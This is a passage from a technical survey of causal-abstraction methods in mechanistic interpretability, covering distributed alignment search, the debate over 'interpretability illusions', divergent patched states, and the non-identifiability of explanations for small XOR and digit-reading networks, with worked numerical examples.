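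The same check gave a different result for the variable *lexrel*, the entailment relation between two words, in BERT. In layer 9, DAS found 256 coordinates for *lexrel* and another 256 for negation, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second search inside the *lexrel* coordinates isolated the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT apparently stored the two words there and computed their relation later. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the first test could not distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words.

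*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar case, in which GPT-2 small adds three numbers. DAS could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 it could locate only the total. An algorithm whose one intermediate variable is the total had perfect IIA at every layer, including those where the numbers were still separate. Perfect IIA for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed it.

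As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained equality networks. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The result supports that conclusion for the 16-neuron network, but more weakly for very wide networks.

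### Translation before grouping

In terms of the theory, DAS adds a step before variables are grouped. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this step a *translation*, a reversible function that expresses a network's activations as the values of new variables. The translated network computes exactly what it did before. A constructive abstraction then groups the new variables, as it grouped neurons in the hand-built network. Setting a new variable usually changes many neurons, each of which still depends partly on the base input.

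How much a match proves depends on which translations one allows. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes the answer to the same–different task directly from all four objects. It also computes whether the left pair matches, but nothing uses the result. No variable in this circuit represents whether the right pair matches. One can still call the unused result B1 and define B2 as 1 when B1 equals the answer and 0 otherwise. This reversible change of variables turns the circuit into the familiar one, where both relations cause the answer. But setting B1 to "same" in the new description means fixing one variable of the original circuit and rewriting the rule that computes another. It is doubtful that the original circuit implements the algorithm in any useful sense.

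Allowing only rotations excludes this re-description, which is not linear, and the much more flexible non-linear maps under which even untrained language models can pass the test. This restriction requires assuming that a network stores each concept along a direction, or in a flat subspace, of its activations. The assumption is known as the *linear representation hypothesis*, and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed the idea in 1986. DAS also assumes that the subspaces of different variables are at right angles.

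The hypothesis is plausible because a layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, which can easily pick out the component along any direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that found linear variables for sentiment, arithmetic, factual recall and syntax, but those studies looked only for linear variables, so they could not have found exceptions. The clearest exception comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. In these networks, a vector's direction indicates the symbol and its length indicates the symbol's position. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no non-linear variable in a pretrained large language model. If one exists, DAS would give it a low score, as it would a variable that is absent.

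### Price ranges in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They asked the model to say yes if a price lay between two amounts and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time.

Layers in Alpaca have 4,096 dimensions, too many to try every subspace size, so Wu and colleagues developed *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each coordinate starts as a blend of base and source, and training gradually forces it to be entirely one or the other. In successful searches, each variable occupied 5–10% of the layer.

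They compared four algorithms. The last column gives the approximate IIA with a random rotation.

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check the price against a bound fit much better than the others. Their scores are about as high as one could expect, since the algorithms are always right and Alpaca is not. The comparison is less fair to the last two algorithms, because Wu and colleagues searched only from the price onwards, and Alpaca could have stored the range or its midpoint at earlier words, where the instruction gives the bounds. The low scores are therefore evidence against these variables only at the positions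 searched.

A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and the task has only two possible answers, so overfitting is a serious concern. On a randomly initialised LLaMA, Boundless DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Its IIA fell to 0% when Wu and colleagues varied the prompts. The alignments from Alpaca transferred much better. One trained on a single price range scored 0.95 on another range. Alignments for both bounds scored 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and the same when the answers changed from yes and no to true and false. These transfer tests are stronger evidence than the original scores, because a rotation that only pushed the output towards "yes" would fail when the right answer was "True".

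### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways to choose the directions for a patch, using the same models and prompt pairs. The simplest method patches the whole vector. Others learn a mask that selects which neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder features to patch. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector by combining a few directions from a large learned set.

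The table shows IIA in per cent for Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the right option, simple questions | Position of the right option, science questions | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 75 (85) |
| Mask over neurons | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 66 (71) |
| Mask over principal components | 52 (81) | 64 (81) | 63 (70) |
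| Mask over autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 48 (62) |

DAS generally did best, which is unsurprising because it alone uses the algorithm's outputs to construct its directions. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as a ceiling for methods that find directions without supervision. More surprisingly, autoencoder features, which are meant to be interpretable, were no better than plain neurons. No method did well on the carried one in two-digit addition.

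In the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues also tried to separate the position and identity signals inside the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2's name-completion circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had not done. They used each signal to predict the logit difference after a patch. With DAS, the mean squared error was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 when they assigned whole heads to each signal.

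In a follow-up competition, one team improved on DAS by adding a non-linear function during training, which raised the average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70% on Llama-3.1 8B. The organisers' report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), warns that more controls are needed, because such a flexible map might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

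Automating the choice of location carries a similar risk. *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to select where to patch. Unless the researchers hid some of its input, this network could select the location based on whether the prompt asked about the attribute they meant to change, and so carry out part of the algorithm itself.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, May 2026) reduces the computation the search needs by comparing effects. The method swaps each of the algorithm's variables across many pairs of inputs and records how the output changes. It does the same for each candidate site in the network, such as a neuron or a layer. It then uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, to pair variables with the sites whose effects are most similar. The resulting weights determine how far to move each site towards its source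 value. The method chooses the number of sites and the overall strength using a separate set of input pairs.

On an equality network with 16 neurons per layer, PLOT reached an average IIA of 0.993 on new pairs using only individual neurons, in about 4 seconds. DAS reached 0.997 in about 184 seconds, so its near-perfect score was not limited to its training pairs. PLOT's score qualifies the claim that neurons cannot express the two relations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had tried only a small selection of neuron sets, and had always replaced a neuron's value completely. PLOT can combine any neurons and move them part of the way to the source value, or past it. But a neuron moved past its source value may take a value that no input produces, so this is a looser test than an interchange intervention.

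On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 2B, Chang and colleagues measured both accuracy and computing time:

| Method | Average IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 0.896 | 510 |
| DAS at layers chosen by PLOT | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT with principal components | 0.861 | 68 |
| Mask over principal components | 0.857 | 15 |

PLOT is most useful here as a quick way to choose layers for DAS. Without DAS, it scored about the same as the mask over principal components and took more than four times as long.

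DAS itself was still in use in 2026. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to pronouns, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it to syntax across languages. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that to compute an IIA, researchers must propose a complete algorithm before they have studied the model, which limits them to tasks they can write an algorithm for. In the Alpaca study, for example, Wu and colleagues could only use the scores to rank the four algorithms they had thought of.

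## A direction that changes the output without carrying the signal

DAS searches for directions along which patching changes a network's output in the way an algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find such a direction even in a part of the network that contributes nothing to the task, which they call an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied that the directions are real and that "illusion" is the wrong word.

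### Three hidden units

The argument starts from a network that copies a number. It multiplies its input $x$ by the weights $(1,0,1)$ to get three hidden units, then adds these up with the weights $(0,2,1)$:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\,h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is *disconnected* and cannot affect the output. The unit $h_2$ is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every input but changing its value would change the output.

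Let the base be $x=1$ and the source $x'=5$, so the hidden states are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching $h_1$ gives $(5,0,1)$, which leaves the output at 1, and patching $h_2$ replaces 0 with 0. But now patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, the unit vector $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$:

$$h^*=h_b+\big[v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big]\,v=(1,0,1)+\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}=(3,2,1).$$

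The output is $2\times2+1=5$, exactly as if we had patched $h_3$. The two inputs differ along $v$ only because they differ in $h_1$, but patching along $v$ also changes $h_2$, which affects the output. The patch therefore uses information from $h_1$ to change the output through $h_2$, although the network never connects them. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction produces the largest change along the dormant one.

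### Name position in GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each MLP layer turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. These dimensions make up the matrix's *nullspace*, and the directions at right angles to it form the *rowspace*.

Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers of the name-completion circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but the name movers should avoid a different position in each. A patch that transfers the position signal should therefore make the model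 answer "John".

They measured the *fractional logit difference decrease* (FLDD), which is 1 minus the patched logit difference divided by the original one. A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and a score above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average after the patch. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts "John". They used DAS to find one direction among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data.

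| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer, yet patching one direction inside it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears when the direction's nullspace part is removed, although patching the nullspace part alone has no effect. The direction's two parts have similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), close to the predicted equal mixture. Projecting the prompts onto the nullspace part separates the two name orders much better than projecting them onto the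 rowspace part.

By contrast, removing the nullspace component of the residual-stream direction made little difference. Every direction in the residual stream can affect something downstream, so the "nullspace" here contains the directions that don't affect the name movers' queries. The residual-stream direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated vectors. Among the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the residual-stream direction for the two name orders.

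A larger subspace in the MLP did not remove the problem. With 100 dimensions, the patch reached an FLDD of 62% and an accuracy of 13%. When Makelov and colleagues split every direction into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patched all the parts separately, FLDD fell to 17% and accuracy to 2%. The same split left the residual-stream result almost unchanged.

In their most informative control, they trained a direction on the neurons of an MLP with random weights, then added the change it caused in that layer's output to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference by more than the original direction had, so the real layer's learned weights are not needed to produce the effect.

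Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing in any MLP that lies between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. The MLP receives the feature as input, so its neuron activations will usually vary with it, including in the nullspace of the MLP's second matrix. That matrix can also write in almost any direction, so some combination of neurons will move the residual stream in the direction the later component reads. DAS only has to combine these two directions. The residual stream at the last token is a safer place to patch because every update to that position passes through it, so the signal cannot bypass the patch.

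### Why a fact can be edited where it is not stored

The same construction may explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers that causal tracing does not pick out. For each of 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knew, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find an MLP direction to patch so that the model would give the other fact's answer. These patches often worked, but patching only the direction's rowspace part or the whole MLP had almost no effect.

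They then proved that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit, which changes the MLP's output at the patched token by the same amount. In the three-unit network, for example, the patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ adds 4 to the output for the input 1. Changing the output weights from $(0,2,1)$ to $(4,2,1)$ also adds 4, by connecting the previously disconnected $h_1$. But the edit is permanent, so it also applies to other inputs, and an input of 2 now gives 10. In GPT-2 XL, replacing the patches with the matching edits made a negligible difference to the answers on the tested prompts.

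Conversely, removing the activation's component along a suitable vector could closely imitate ROME's edits from layer 20 to layer 35. Without the vector's nullspace part, the new answer's probability rose by less than 0.1% of the maximum possible increase. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a pathway that the model did not use before, whether or not the layer stores the fact. That is acceptable for an edit, which is meant to change the model.

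### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) first objects to treating overlap with the nullspace as a warning sign. A network's states vary in whatever directions its inputs and earlier layers produce. These directions need not be at right angles to the nullspace of the next matrix, so a faithful direction will usually overlap with it too. In the three-unit network, even the $h_3$ direction has 80% of its squared length in the nullspace, because moving $h_3$ up by 2 and $h_2$ down by 1 leaves the output unchanged.

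They also deny that DAS gave a misleading result in GPT-2. In causal abstraction, IIA measures how good an alignment is, and an IIA of 4.2% means the search failed, since the model itself gets about 92% of the prompts right. When they repeated the name-position experiment, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any position information. On this view, DAS gave the correct result in both places.

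The result looks like a success only under FLDD, which they criticise because it can be large when behaviour hardly changes. If an intervention lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the wrong name taking the rest, FLDD is about 50%. That is correct, but GPT-2's average logit difference was much larger than in this example, at about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% decrease lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even though the answer stays the same.

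Low accuracy at one site is also weaker evidence than they suggest. Four S-inhibition heads write the position signal, so changing one component may not be enough to flip the answer. When Wu and colleagues tested the heads in layer 8 one at a time, they found an IIA of 0% for every head, including 8.6 and 8.10, which belong to the circuit. They concluded that the information was spread across heads. By the same reasoning, an IIA of 4.2% does not prove that an MLP contributes nothing. Still, a researcher who required a high IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction as the position variable.

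Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so it could easily have overfitted. The algorithm behind the test was also trivial, since it only returned the source's answer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what DAS would find with a proper training set. The criticism matters less for the explanation of fact editing, because ROME also optimises its edits for one fact at a time.

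### Checking the arithmetic

Wu and colleagues try to show that the rowspace test rejects even the good direction in the three-unit network. They split $(0,0,1)$ into a nullspace part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a rowspace part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching along the full direction gives 5. They calculate that patching along the rowspace part gives only 1.8, so 80% of the effect is gone.

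The figure of 1.8 is an artefact of the vector's length. The patching formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference between source and base and once to move the state. A vector shorter than 1 therefore reduces the effect by the square of its length, which here is 0.2. A standard subspace patch uses a unit vector. Scaling the rowspace part to length 1 gives $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, and the patch becomes

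$$(1,0,1)+\frac{4}{\sqrt5}\cdot\frac{(0,2,1)}{\sqrt5}=(1,\,1.6,\,1.8),\qquad y=3.2+1.8=5.$$

Nothing is lost. A footnote in the reply says that normalising the vectors would make the supposed illusion even larger, but it makes it vanish. The same holds for the direction that was meant to be illusory:

| Direction | Output after patching | Rowspace part, unscaled | Rowspace part, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
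| $(0,0,1)$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The rowspace test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. With a single output, the rowspace is one line, so all directions that affect the output have the same rowspace part once that part is scaled to length 1. Without this scaling, the test would even favour the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory.

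The rowspace of GPT-2's MLP has 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions there. Makelov and colleagues also used unit vectors, so shortening the vector did not cause the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching along the full direction and patching along its rowspace part move the MLP's output in the same direction, but by different distances. If the effect is roughly proportional to the distance, patching along the full direction moved the output about three and a half times as far as the actual difference between the prompts along the rowspace direction would.

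### Several valid descriptions

Wu and colleagues also point out that the three-unit network has more than one correct abstraction. Suppose we replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the coordinates $a=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2$. The output is then

$$y=\sqrt2\,a+\sqrt2\,b+h_3=x-x+x.$$

In this description, the network has two positive copies of the input and one negative copy. Patching $a$ gives $5-1+1$, and patching $h_3$ gives $1-1+5$. Either $a$ or $h_3$ can stand for the algorithm's variable, and causal abstraction provides no basis for choosing between them.

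Makelov and colleagues had made a similar concession in their own paper. They show that another rotation makes $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ the direction that carries the signal, and the other two directions are then one disconnected and one dormant. In these coordinates, the original $h_3$ direction is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant ones, so the two candidates exchange roles. They call the distinction between the kinds of direction "artificial" in this example and say they use it only for exposition.

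Makelov and colleagues argue in their defence that a real model's components limit which rotations make sense. We can imitate this in the small network by treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the MLP and $h_3$ as the residual stream that bypasses it. Patching the whole "MLP" then leaves the output at 1, while patching one direction inside it gives 5, much as in GPT-2. The rotation that exchanges the roles has to mix $h_3$ with the other two units, which in a transformer would mean mixing an MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They find this description less natural because heads and MLPs seem to do different things.

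But the $x-x+x$ description leaves $h_3$ unchanged, so requiring a description to respect the components does not exclude it. The layer 8 MLP could likewise contain two position signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out, though they think it unlikely that strong signals cancel almost exactly in every MLP between the heads that write a feature and those that read it. Their best evidence is the experiment with random weights. One could also describe a random layer as containing cancelling signals, but that would not be evidence about what GPT-2 learned.

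Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Both sides accept that a patch along one of these directions changes the output. The reply is right that overlap with the nullspace does not make a direction spurious, and that the small network cannot settle which direction is the true one. The original paper still gives good reason not to treat a direction's effect as proof that the network normally uses it, especially when patching the whole component has no effect. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat these directions as a special case of a wider problem, in which the direction that steers the output can be active on ordinary inputs.

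### How far patched states leave the usual range

Moving a dormant direction puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs do not produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such states *divergent* and study how often interventions produce them.

Some divergence is nearly unavoidable. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its states for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates is guaranteed to stay inside a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

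The hand-built same–different network meets this condition if we patch its neurons in pairs, because its inputs can produce any state of the left pair together with any state of the right pair. But swapping $h_1$ alone can give $(1,1)$, a state that no input produces.

Grant and colleagues also tested three methods on trained models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS in the setting of the Alpaca study. They compared the modified states with natural ones using the *earth mover's distance*, roughly the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the modified states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this divergence does not invalidate the methods.

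Distance from the natural states would also be a poor test, on its own, for an illusory direction. In the three-unit network, these states lie on the line $(x,0,x)$. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which uses the dormant unit, produces $(3,2,1)$, at a distance of 2.45 from that line. Patching $h_3$ produces $(1,0,5)$, which is farther away, at 2.83.

### When divergence matters

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it lies in the nullspace of the next matrix, because the matrix's output doesn't change. Divergence outside the nullspace can also be harmless. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a variable, a patch can give it an unusual size without affecting anything that follows. Grant and colleagues insist that whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect a layer's total output may still alter the individual products of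 weights and activations, which would mislead someone studying them.

Their main example of harmful divergence is a small ReLU network that assigns an input to class A if its score is above zero. They add the average difference between the A states and the B states to a B state. This raises the score from 0 to 0.5, as expected if the patch had transferred the property that makes an input an A. But the whole increase comes from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural A and B state, so the patch changes the classification by a route the network does not otherwise use.

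Grant and colleagues check this by moving the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, after which the network no longer assigns it to A. This check is weaker than it looks because the nearest point is the exact average of the A states, and the network also gives that average a score of 0. The silent unit is better evidence because we can directly observe that only the patch switches it on.

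Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. The paper demonstrates this by adding a third class, C, and a context input to the network. The patched state is still classified as A when the context value is low, but it becomes C once the value passes 0.75, whereas the natural A and B states become C only above 1.25. A test that used only low context values would miss this difference. The paper therefore recommends reporting any divergence outside the nullspace and testing patches in varied contexts, though nobody can test all of them.

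### Training patches to stay close to natural states

Their proposed remedy changes what DAS optimises. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the value $u$ and another has the value $w$. The *counterfactual latent* loss takes natural states in which the variables have those values, averages them, and penalises the patched state $\hat h$ for differing from the average $h_{CL}$:

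$$\mathcal L_{CL}=\tfrac12\,\lVert \hat h-h_{CL}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{CL}).$$

In the three-unit network with a source of 5, the target is $(5,0,5)$. Patching along $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ reaches it exactly, so this direction would have a lower loss than both $h_3$ and the mixture with the dormant unit. It includes the disconnected $h_1$, which is consistent with the reply's point that a good direction may overlap with the nullspace.

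Grant and colleagues added the loss to Boundless DAS in the Alpaca setting. With a small weight on the loss, divergence fell while IIA stayed the same. On synthetic data with ten classes, they also tried a version that applies only to the directions assigned to the algorithm's variables. Ordinary DAS had an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along those directions and an IIA of 0.997. With the new loss alone, the distance was 0.007 and the IIA was 0.999.

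The benefit was clearer when they trained an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. In that test, the new loss gave a higher IIA than ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in IIA on the other group, and runs with more divergence had lower IIA. Divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but this evidence comes from a simple artificial task.

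Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden routes. The loss penalises both harmless and harmful divergence, and it relies on the proposed algorithm to choose its target natural states. If the algorithm is wrong, the loss may pull the patch towards natural states that have little to do with the variables the network uses.

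## A small XOR network with thousands of valid explanations

In the three-unit network that copies a number, either of two directions could stand for the algorithm's variable, and causal abstraction gave no reason to prefer either. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if exactly one candidate meets the criteria for a valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to list every candidate.

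### Counting the candidates

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then work out what its components compute, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues did for name completion. Others start with an algorithm and search for activations that match its variables, as in DAS.

Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When they started with circuits, they found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then read each circuit as a set of logic gates by treating every neuron's activations as 0 or 1 and labelling the neuron with a gate, such as AND or OR, that fit those values. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, which makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and reading. When they started with algorithms, they considered only two candidates but found 159 mappings onto the network with perfect IIA.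 All 159 were minimal, meaning they included no unnecessary neurons.

The counts grew with the width of the network and fell when they trained it on more tasks, presumably because extra tasks leave fewer spare neurons. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the problem isn't confined to logic gates.

Some differences between explanations don't matter. If we read a neuron's high activation as 0 instead of 1, an AND gate becomes a NAND gate, and we can redefine the next gate to compensate. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a general result about such relabellings when each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. Any reversible change inside the blocks, followed by any reordering of compatible coordinates, preserves every constructive abstraction built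 on those blocks, as long as the researcher updates the assignment to match. Every other reversible change breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

Their example of a harmful change replaces $(x_1,x_2)$ with $(x_1\oplus x_2,\,x_2)$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. In the new coordinates, setting $x_1$ to 0 means copying the second coordinate into the first, which is no longer an intervention that fixes a variable at a constant. A raw count of gate readings may exaggerate the disagreement because it can include harmless relabellings, but some pairs of explanations differ by much more than a relabelling.

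### Two programs for the same network

Here are two programs for XOR:

```
either = x1 or x2
both   = x1 and x2
answer = either and not both
```

```
only1  = x1 and not x2
only2  = x2 and not x1
answer = only1 or only2
```

A network with four hidden units can contain both:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\quad c=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad d=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

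$$y=a-2b+c+d$$

The answer is 1 if $y$ is above 0.5. To test a circuit, we set the other hidden units to zero.

| Input | $a,b,c,d$ | Full network | Only $a$ and $b$ | Only $c$ and $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits are among the six sets of hidden units, out of 16 possible, that compute XOR without error. Units $a$ and $b$ fit the program with `either` and `both`, while $c$ and $d$ fit the one with `only1` and `only2`.

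As accounts of the whole network, though, the two programs are incompatible, because each leaves out the units that the other uses, and patching the intact network shows that both are wrong. If the program with `either` is right, copying $a$ from (0,0) into the run on (1,0) should change the answer to 0. But $c$ is still 1, so $y=1$ and the answer stays at 1. Copying $c$ from (0,0) instead also leaves the answer at 1, whereas the program with `only1` predicts that it changes to 0.

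Both explanations in such a pair can pass interchange interventions. Suppose a different network computes `either`, `both` and a copy of `x1` in its first layer. Its second layer then computes `only1` as "`either` and not `both` and `x1`", and `only2` as "`either` and not `both` and not `x1`". The output is "`only1` or `only2`". Patching `either` or `both` always gives the output that the program with those variables predicts, whatever the copy of `x1` holds. Patching `only1` or `only2` always gives the output that the other program predicts. Both programs have an IIA of 100%, and they don't conflict because one longer program contains them both.

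### Two inputs that are always equal

*A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where even a perfect match seems to get the mechanism wrong. The low-level model is:

```
x3 = x1
x4 = x2
x5 = x3
```

The output, `x5`, depends on `x1` and not on `x2`. Suppose the only allowed inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), and the proposed explanation is the chain `y2 = y1`, `y3 = y2`, with `y1` assigned to `x2`, `y2` to `x3` and `y3` to `x5`. This wrongly makes `x2` the cause of the output.

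With no intervention, both models give all 0s on (0,0) and all 1s on (1,1). Setting `y2` to some value corresponds to setting `x3` to the same value, and the output then equals that value in both models. The post allows interventions only on intermediate variables, so no other checks remain and the wrong explanation passes.

The explanation fails if we may also patch `x2` alone. According to the chain, copying `x2` from (1,1) into (0,0) should change the output to 1, but `x1` is still 0, so the output stays at 0. The base and the source are both allowed inputs, but the patched state, (0,1), is not. If we treat the two inputs as a single variable and patch them together, the explanation passes again. Whether it passes therefore depends on which interventions we allow, as it did for the value maps of the hand-built same–different network.

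One commenter replied that it is acceptable for an explanation to hold only on a narrow set of inputs, provided it includes the condition, here `x1 = x2`. The post's author answered that adding the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. The condition is enough for predicting the output on those inputs, but anyone who plans to change `x2` also needs to know which interventions the explanation covers.

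Another commenter pointed out that any abstraction tested on finitely many inputs can fail on a new one, because one can always add a rule to the network that applies only to that input. The author agreed but said the puzzle is about a separate problem, misdescribing the mechanism on the original inputs.

### Fifty networks that read digits

Trained networks can have the same problem. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) audited 50 networks that take three handwritten digits as input, each in red or green ink. A digit counts as large if it is at least 5. One digit is a pointer, which selects the left digit if the pointer is small and the right digit if it is large. The network should output whether the selected digit is large.

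A small separate network reads each digit and reduces it to one bit. In the images available to the auditor, red ink always goes with large digits and green with small ones. Each bit could therefore depend on shape, on colour, on both being "large", or on at least one being "large". With three digits, that leaves $4^3=64$ candidate abstractions, which agree on every image of this kind, so more such images can't distinguish them. Networks that read only the colour scored 100% on held-out images, but the intended explanation, in which the bits depend on shape, mispredicted 52% of interventions that changed one or two variables. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that an auditor who only observes will mispredict at least 36% of these interventions for some network that fits the observations.

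Their remedy is to intervene where the candidates disagree:

1. Choose an edit, such as recolouring a digit or swapping it for one of the other size, for which the remaining candidates predict different outputs.
2. Make the edit, run the network, and discard the candidates that were wrong.
3. Stop when the remaining candidates agree about every edit up to a chosen size, measured by the number of variables it changes.

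For edits to at most two variables, this never took more than six interventions. Fewer than six can't guarantee success with 64 candidates, since five yes-or-no answers can separate at most 32. On average, the interventions changed 8.6 variables in total, compared with 25.9 when the auditor chose edits at random. Across 53,496 runs with several sizes and selection methods, the resulting certificate was correct whenever one of the 64 candidates matched the network.

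A certificate guarantees agreement on edits up to the stated size, and several candidates may remain. Suppose the pointer selects the right digit. Testing how the network would read a left digit whose ink doesn't match its size then requires changing both the pointer and the left digit, so no single edit can do it. All four possibilities for the left digit remain, but they make the same predictions about single edits.

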